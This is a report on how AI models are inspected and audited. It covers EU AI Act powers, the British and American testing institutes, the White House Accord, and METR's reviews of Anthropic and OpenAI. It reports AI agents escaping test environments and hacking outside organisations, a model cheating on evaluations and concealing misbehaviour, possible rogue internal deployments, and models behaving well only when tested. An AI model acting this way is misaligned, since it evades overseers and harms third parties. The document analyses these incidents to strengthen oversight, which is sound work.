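The evidence for some individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the reformed group or from auditors having more money to do good work.

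Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. An auditor paid a generous fixed fee could still invent readings if there were no risk of a repeat visit. Repeat visits would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business.

Gujarat adopted only some of the package. Since 2015 a computer system has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But by 2019 the regulator had not introduced the repeat measurements, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a funder of the study. The experiment doesn't show how well this reduced version works.

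The full set of measures would be hard to copy for AI. Random assignment needs a pool of competent inspectors, all of whom the developer must trust with its secrets, and few organisations can inspect a frontier model. Repeat measurement is easier in one respect, because a second team can run the same tests on the same model, but repeating tests cannot settle a judgement such as whether a company manages its risks well. Inspectors paid by the company they inspect can still be candid, as the reports of the Huawei-funded evaluation centre show, but GCHQ supervised that centre's work.

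### Who inspects the auditors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges still choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. The danger of this became obvious in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in the previous year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors can sell to clients but let companies keep paying for their audits. Congress also did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, had spoken in favour of it.

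Instead, the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. The board is formally a private nonprofit, but the SEC oversees it, and its funding comes from a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Its inspectors read the auditors' files on selected clients to check whether the evidence supported the auditors' opinions.

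Each inspection report has a public part, which describes faulty audits without naming the clients. The board publishes its criticisms of a firm's general quality controls only if the firm fails to correct the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix weaknesses, but investors don't learn of those fixed in time and may learn of the others very late. In 2011 the board published such criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest firms, from a report it had completed in 2008.

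The inspections seem to improve audits. Some foreign governments long refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. In a 2016 study, he found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. But the board still finds that many auditors don't gather enough evidence for their opinions, including in about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023. That figure overstates the problem across all audits, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones.

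The board that inspects auditors can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and used them to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. The lists came from former board employees KPMG had hired and from a current employee who hoped to work there. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over staff cheating on training exams. The case supports requiring AI inspectors to wait before joining a developer, and keeping the choice of tests secret from developers.

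Reviewers also need independence from the decisions they review. Federal Reserve Board staff in Washington evaluated the San Francisco office that supervised SVB, and never rated its bank supervision below "effective" from 2019 to 2022. The same staff had taken part in decisions about SVB, including the decision to postpone lowering the bank's rating, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

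## Government bodies that test or inspect AI models

The European Union has given officials legal powers to inspect AI models. Britain and the United States have institutes that test new models, but only when the developer agrees. The US government has also persuaded six companies to hire outside auditors under an accord signed in September 2026.

### Inspection powers in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

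The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *Article 92*, an official guide to that part of the Act, the office can evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying or to investigate systemic risks. It can evaluate a model for compliance only after it has asked the developer for information and found the answers insufficient. An investigation of systemic risks will typically follow an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

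Article 92 lets the European Commission demand access to a model, including its source code. Source code alone would reveal fairly little, because a model's abilities lie mostly in its weights. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it also ask for access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

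The Commission may order the developer to stop logging the Commission's queries, since the developer could use those logs to train the model for the tests. KPMG's use of secret inspection lists shows that this risk is realistic.

The Commission appoints and pays any outside experts. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through public procurement. It must first consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. Neither kind of tie automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer may object to an appointment but cannot veto it.

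Article 78 obliges the Commission, its experts and everyone else who applies the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when it is no longer needed. An exception to the confidentiality duty, based on the EU's trade secrets law, protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

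Neither article requires the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. It could inspect a model and settle any problems with the developer without telling the public, as bank regulators often do. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish their yearly audit reports.

If an evaluation goes badly, the Commission, unlike a private evaluator, can require the developer to reduce a risk and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as warning that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if the developer appears to have broken the Act.

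A developer that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. A few of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's whole file without redactions, but they may not share the contents with the developer. Knowledgeable opponents therefore test the Commission's evidence, which would not have happened with Pasquale's proposed council. But they represent the developer, and nobody is assigned to argue that the Commission was too lenient.

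### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright among their subjects.

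The EU's AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered external evaluation as well as security.

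These reports all describe written questions, and none describes officials or their experts examining a model under Article 92. A compliance check has to start with written questions, so it is too early to infer that the Commission is reluctant to examine models.

The law may also limit what it can do. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents, partly because the Act regulates models on the European market, while these models got loose during the companies' own tests.

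### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

Developers can also meet the Act's requirements by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer whose model poses systemic risks must have independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models, and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer chooses them, so the Code has the same weakness as the old pollution audits in Gujarat, although the AI Office can ask the developer to justify its choice.

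The Code excuses a developer from outside testing in two situations:

- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the full assessment.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

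The exception for safe models avoids repeating the same tests on every minor update. However, the developer makes the comparison itself, so no outside evaluator would notice a mistake. The exception for failed searches is more worrying, because a developer can make the search harder by offering little time or restrictive terms.

A developer that relies on either exception must explain why in its report to the AI Office, which can challenge the explanation. If outsiders did test the model, the developer must include their reports as far as confidentiality allows. The developer only has to publish a summary of its report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information.

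The Code's terms for outside research are more generous after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone bypassed them. The developer may not analyse evaluators' queries without permission or take legal action against them for good-faith research.

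### The British and American institutes

Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up an institute of the same name soon afterwards. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one, which is part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The two governments appoint and pay the inspectors, so developers have no financial hold over them. But neither institute can require a developer to hand over a model. The American institute made its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

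The agreements' full terms are mostly secret, but in September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of the access they had given. OpenAI let the British testers use prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that do not refuse dangerous requests. The testers could also read the chain of thought of the AI monitor that checks conversations for biological risks. Anthropic gave similar access. This is much more than customers get, although neither company mentioned sharing a model's weights.

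In testing, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could take control of that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse. These facts come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose, so the public cannot be sure whether it left other flaws unfixed.

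The British institute publishes only some of its results. It withholds commercially sensitive information, anything that might harm national security, and details of its methods that would help a developer game the tests. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colour, so readers could not tell whose model had done worst. It has since named the models in some of its reports.

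One such report, from April 2026, covered the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

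The institute warned that its simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target. Readers learned the scores, the outline of the tests and the tests' main weakness, but did not get the full records of what the model had done or a judgement on whether Anthropic should release it. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

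CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but has published few of them. Its most detailed early report covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download the weights for. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

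A developer can avoid this kind of embarrassment by keeping its weights private and not inviting the testers, as Anthropic did in Britain in September 2026. Even when testers find a serious problem, the institutes cannot delay the release and can only warn the developer and their own governments.

### Secret rules for federal testing

An executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded voluntary testing in the United States. Under the order, the federal government can check the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

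Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government agreed on a framework for this testing with leading AI companies in August but kept it private. In September, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework and argued that the government should develop it openly (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

They had a good case, because the government has reason to hide its test questions and the flaws it finds, but not its procedure. Similarly, the American surveillance court had little reason to hide how it interpreted the law. While the framework stays private, outsiders cannot tell what a developer has agreed to show the government or whether the developer has kept that agreement.

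### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The two-page accord has four parts, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

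The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

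On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. The company also writes those standards itself, so a company with undemanding standards could pass its audit easily. Financial auditors, by contrast, check accounts against rules the client did not write. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would help if those standards were strict enough.

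The auditor's task is also unclear. Mascellino describes it as assessing whether the controls work. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers instead to monitoring model safety, which could mean testing the models themselves.

The most obvious gap concerns the auditors' independence. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict because it did other work for Enron while auditing it. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from the accreditation rules she recommends.

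The published accounts of the accord and the December deadlines include no rule about what the auditor may see and no duty to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee. One company could therefore give its auditor a few policy documents, file the report and claim to have kept its promise, while another could let a team of specialists test its unreleased models and publish what they found. The public would have trouble telling these companies apart unless they disclosed the terms of their audits.

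A company that ignores its auditor faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. For now, only the board committee is responsible for making a company act, and its members owe their duties to the company.

### Should the inspector be public or private?

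The best argument for a public inspector is its legal power. That power can help even when nobody uses it, because a developer that knows officials could demand its model's weights may prefer to negotiate. However, the Federal Reserve had ample powers over Silicon Valley Bank but did not use them in time.

Governments also know things that private evaluators do not. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is classified. A private auditor could not easily do this work, so Anthropic has worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons on such tests.

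Voters can remove a government that protects a dangerous industry, and legislators can question its officials, whereas nobody elects a private evaluator. However, this democratic control also lets politicians change what an inspector looks for. When the Commerce Department renamed the American institute in June 2025, it also told the institute to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That task gives the institute a reason to soften its public criticism of American companies.

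CAISI's publications have been more forthcoming about Chinese models than about American ones, which is consistent with this worry but could also have an innocent explanation. CAISI tests many American models before release, using confidential information from developers who could withdraw their cooperation, while no agreement restricts what it says about a model that anyone can download.

Britain's AI Security Institute has its own conflict of interest. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their products in public services. A report that embarrasses either company could also embarrass the department. A private evaluator that takes no money from developers or governments would be freer to publish such a report.

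The British institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its testers found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed. It is a counterexample to the common assumption that private evaluators are more skilled because governments pay less and hire slowly. Private evaluators have also struggled to keep up. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods independent auditors use to evaluate them.

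The argument about speed is stronger, at least against a regulator such as the Commission. Before the Commission can inspect a model, it has to consult the member states' representatives, issue a decision specifying the access it wants, and perhaps appoint experts. The developer may have released a newer model by the time the experts report. A private evaluator with a standing agreement can start as soon as the developer has a model to show, and so can the British and American institutes. This suggests that the delay comes from the legal procedure rather than from public ownership.

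Private evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill, though they may be far removed from politics. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint private experts and give them its own right of access. This would help evaluators who have the skill to inspect a frontier model but no power to demand access. However, the most experienced evaluators usually gained their experience through agreements with developers, which the Commission has to count against their independence. If it applies the independence requirement strictly, it may have few competent people left to appoint.

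## METR's reviews of AI companies from outside

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, has tested frontier models in cooperation with their developers since March 2023. At the time, it was a team inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it became independent that December. It studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

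METR relies on donations, including grants from The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, and from Britain's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little by advising the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it also refuses payment for its evaluations and risk assessments. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

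METR does not depend on AI developers to pay its salaries. But it uses large amounts of free computing time on their models, and it can inspect unreleased models and internal records only with a company's permission.

METR's confidentiality rules also restrict what its staff may say. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR tells staff not to comment on AI companies using non-public information. The public can therefore learn what staff discover in confidence only through official publications, so the terms on which METR publishes are very important.

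### Early tests under non-disclosure agreements

In its first tests, METR examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

Some people took METR for an auditor. METR later explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything, and that its tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, whether it would become an auditor depended partly on whether governments wanted to do the work themselves and whether companies would grant enough access.

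By September 2026 METR had published 15 reports on model evaluations, 12 of them in partnership with developers. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without the developers' involvement.

OpenAI gave METR much better access for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, crediting this access and better methods for making the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models. METR used AI to review the model's chain of thought, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about anything that might make the test results misleading. The answers raised METR's confidence in its results, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

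OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed: some details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But METR's confidence rested partly on OpenAI's answers to the checklist, and readers could not see exactly how firm those answers were.

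METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances when it evaluated the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities. METR assumed the assurances were true without verifying them. It also had little time. On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and said that METR should ideally repeat its work. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

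### How METR judges Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic chose a different arrangement for its risk reports, in which it wrote the case for its models' safety and METR reviewed the argument. METR also saw the passages that Anthropic planned to cut and told the public whether the cuts were reasonable. METR applied the same four criteria in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Both reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

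| Criterion | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what did Anthropic cut? | Fairly small passages on training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models, and internal research | Five passages, each marked by a footnote |
| Justification: were its stated reasons right? | Yes. The material was commercially sensitive or could have helped someone misuse a model | Mostly. METR had reservations about two of the labels |
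| Balance: did the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing? | Yes. Publication would have done little for transparency or safety, or even harmed them | Yes, but Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality: did the cuts matter to METR's assessment? | Yes, in the case of estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it | Not much |

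METR asked Anthropic to summarise the material cuts in the first report. The published version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing, which METR could not verify, but it did not include the estimate itself.

METR's comments help readers judge whether a redaction hides a trade secret or bad news. In 2025, METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the right place. But the criteria apply only to passages that Anthropic wrote and then removed. METR did not judge whether the report on Opus 4.6 should have included other facts that Anthropic had told METR privately. A company could therefore get a favorable review of its redactions by leaving awkward facts out of the first draft.

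### Errors that came to light

The most useful result of the 2025 review was that Anthropic corrected a claim about its training. Developers who penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought may teach it to hide its reasoning, which makes the chain of thought less reliable as evidence. Anthropic's checklist answers at first indicated that pressure from such penalties had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

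METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person and found no substantial inconsistencies in their account. One interview is a weak check on a company's word, but the right to question staff privately could be valuable if METR had time to use it.

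In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate scientific research and found an error in how Anthropic had counted survey answers. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model had reached the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic had followed up with five who originally answered otherwise. METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five never directly changed their answer, but Anthropic counted it as negative. METR learned this only because Anthropic told it in private correspondence.

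The survey would have been flawed even if the answers had been counted correctly. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as someone who saw none. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because the model had been on sale for months without any credible report of such automation. A reviewer working before release would not have had the second reason.

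By the time of METR (2026), METR had published two versions of each of its reviews from that year. One assessed Anthropic's report as METR received it, and the other took account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first, because otherwise a company could fix its mistakes during the review and the public would never learn how good its unaided work had been.

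Anthropic had the right to veto both these reviews but did not use it. In March METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and in May Anthropic requested no cuts. METR said it wanted future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not block a review. In October, Anthropic still held a veto over the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

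METR obtained more freedom for its Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. Instead of judging one model before its release, METR examined how four companies were using AI agents internally between 16 February and 16 March. The work went through these steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed pilot agreements. These gave them no right to approve the final report, but each could withdraw without any announcement until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
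2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought instead of the summary that customers often get.
3. METR sent the companies a questionnaire. They supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.
4. METR combined the answers with its own tests, public research, and information about past incidents in which agents had misbehaved.
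5. It wrote a private report for each company.
6. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have facts removed or made anonymous.
7. METR wrote a single public report. The companies received a draft a week before the planned publication date, for information only. METR made minor edits after their comments, to correct or add facts.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

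METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents this as a firmer conclusion than its earlier projects allowed, because of the wider access. Periodic assessment of a whole company also covers models it never releases. The drawback is delay, since METR expected the danger to grow substantially within months and its information was already two months old when it reached readers. Tests before each release would at least have given readers some information about every new public model.

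The companies' right to withdraw silently was a bigger concession. Readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left because it disliked its private report. By contrast, the commission for Facebook's academic partners had to announce publicly if Facebook withheld information the commission needed.

METR also decided which redactions to mention. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but admitted that they had removed some interesting supporting details. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting cuts because it needed good relations with the companies. METR was unusually open about these compromises and wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

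### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

A month later, METR returned to the older terms. In a note on independence at the start of its 26 June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, and access to the raw chain of thought. It also updated its answers to the main questions from the Frontier Risk Report and shared information about incidents inside the company.

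METR tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR treated cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the test instead of doing the task. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither number robust. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

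METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

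The published text includes unwelcome findings, such as that the model had concealed misbehaviour, which suggests that OpenAI kept to the understanding. But METR's overall verdict did not threaten the release, so the understanding has not been tested in a harder case. The public also cannot rely on a promise that is not in the contract, however well both sides have behaved so far.

### The case against testing only finished models

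METR had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that even a well-run test before release misses much of the danger. It said such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, whereas a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal its weights, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended. METR therefore wanted companies to forecast the abilities of their next models and test them for dangerous abilities before using them widely. It also asked for tighter security, monitoring of internal use and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

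AI companies can use models internally for a significant time before releasing them. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similarly capable models internally 60 days before the release.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against the people in charge of them, argued in September that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that outside testing is meaningful only if embedded evaluators have the same access as employees.

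A second problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model with this ability could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. METR found Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. But METR worried that if a later model misbehaved much less, it would not know whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. It thought that only deep access to the company's internal systems could settle the question.

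The best counterargument is that outsiders may not understand what this access shows them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a company's own teams know its systems and development processes deeply, and that outside assessment can complement their work but not replace it. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. A company might therefore expose its most valuable secrets to people less able than its own staff to interpret them. Testing the finished model requires the company to reveal fewer secrets and examines something the public will use. METR agrees that these tests prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking, and does not want companies to drop them.

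Apollo argues that detecting deception takes different skills from building models, and that one outside team could apply those skills at several companies. That would require outside reviews to become normal practice rather than something one cooperative developer allows. Apollo would benefit from this change, since more companies would then need evaluators like it.

An outsider who knows less than a company's staff can still ask a question that the staff have not investigated. Anthropic's staff knew much more than METR about how they had trained their models, but they corrected their account of the pressure on the chain of thought only after METR asked for details. Finding enough outsiders is a harder problem. Axios reported that evaluators were already struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing. A permanent team at each company would require more people than occasional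 tests do.

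## METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not its rivals did. Under the pledge, which Gyges quotes, evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. METR had been asking for something like this since it began arguing that tests before release miss much of the danger.

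Pressure for outside checks was growing at the time. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August.

### The terms of October 2026

Anthropic announced the details on 15 October, presenting the arrangement partly as a way to keep its promise under the White House Accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The six METR employees use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This could matter as much as the tools, since the academics who studied Facebook in 2020 depended on the company's staff to tell them what data existed.

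METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic gave up the right to block them. The company can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. Сизов quotes Anthropic's examples: customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and details of its models' architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

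These terms are much better for the public than the earlier ones, which let Anthropic stop a review altogether. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under Anthropic's veto because METR had taken on their review before the announcement, although it came out five days afterwards. They expected different terms in future.

METR had published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. As METR later applied it, the approach gave METR the right to tell readers whether a company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers know which conclusions to treat with more caution. Anthropic's terms also let METR call a particular redaction unjustified, which gives the company a reason to consider each one carefully.

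Categories agreed in advance prevent a company from inventing a reason for secrecy when it finds an embarrassing sentence. The protection depends on how the categories are worded. Read strictly, "model architecture" would cover the design of a neural network, but a loose reading could cover much of what METR learns about how Anthropic trains its models.

Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio, a nonprofit focused on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In October it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. METR's terms may not apply to all of them, so readers of another evaluator's report would need to check what that evaluator could see and publish.

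### How METR measured the speed-up

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of how AI affects Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may improve its models faster and faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point, "recursive self-improvement", at which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point.

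METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they amounted to about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work over the eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but received free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure and sell access to their models. It used most of them to analyse data.

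Anthropic gave METR figures on the main stages of training, the computing power used in each, and the benchmark scores of internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage saying that Anthropic also shared its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for the models that mattered most to the result.

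Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

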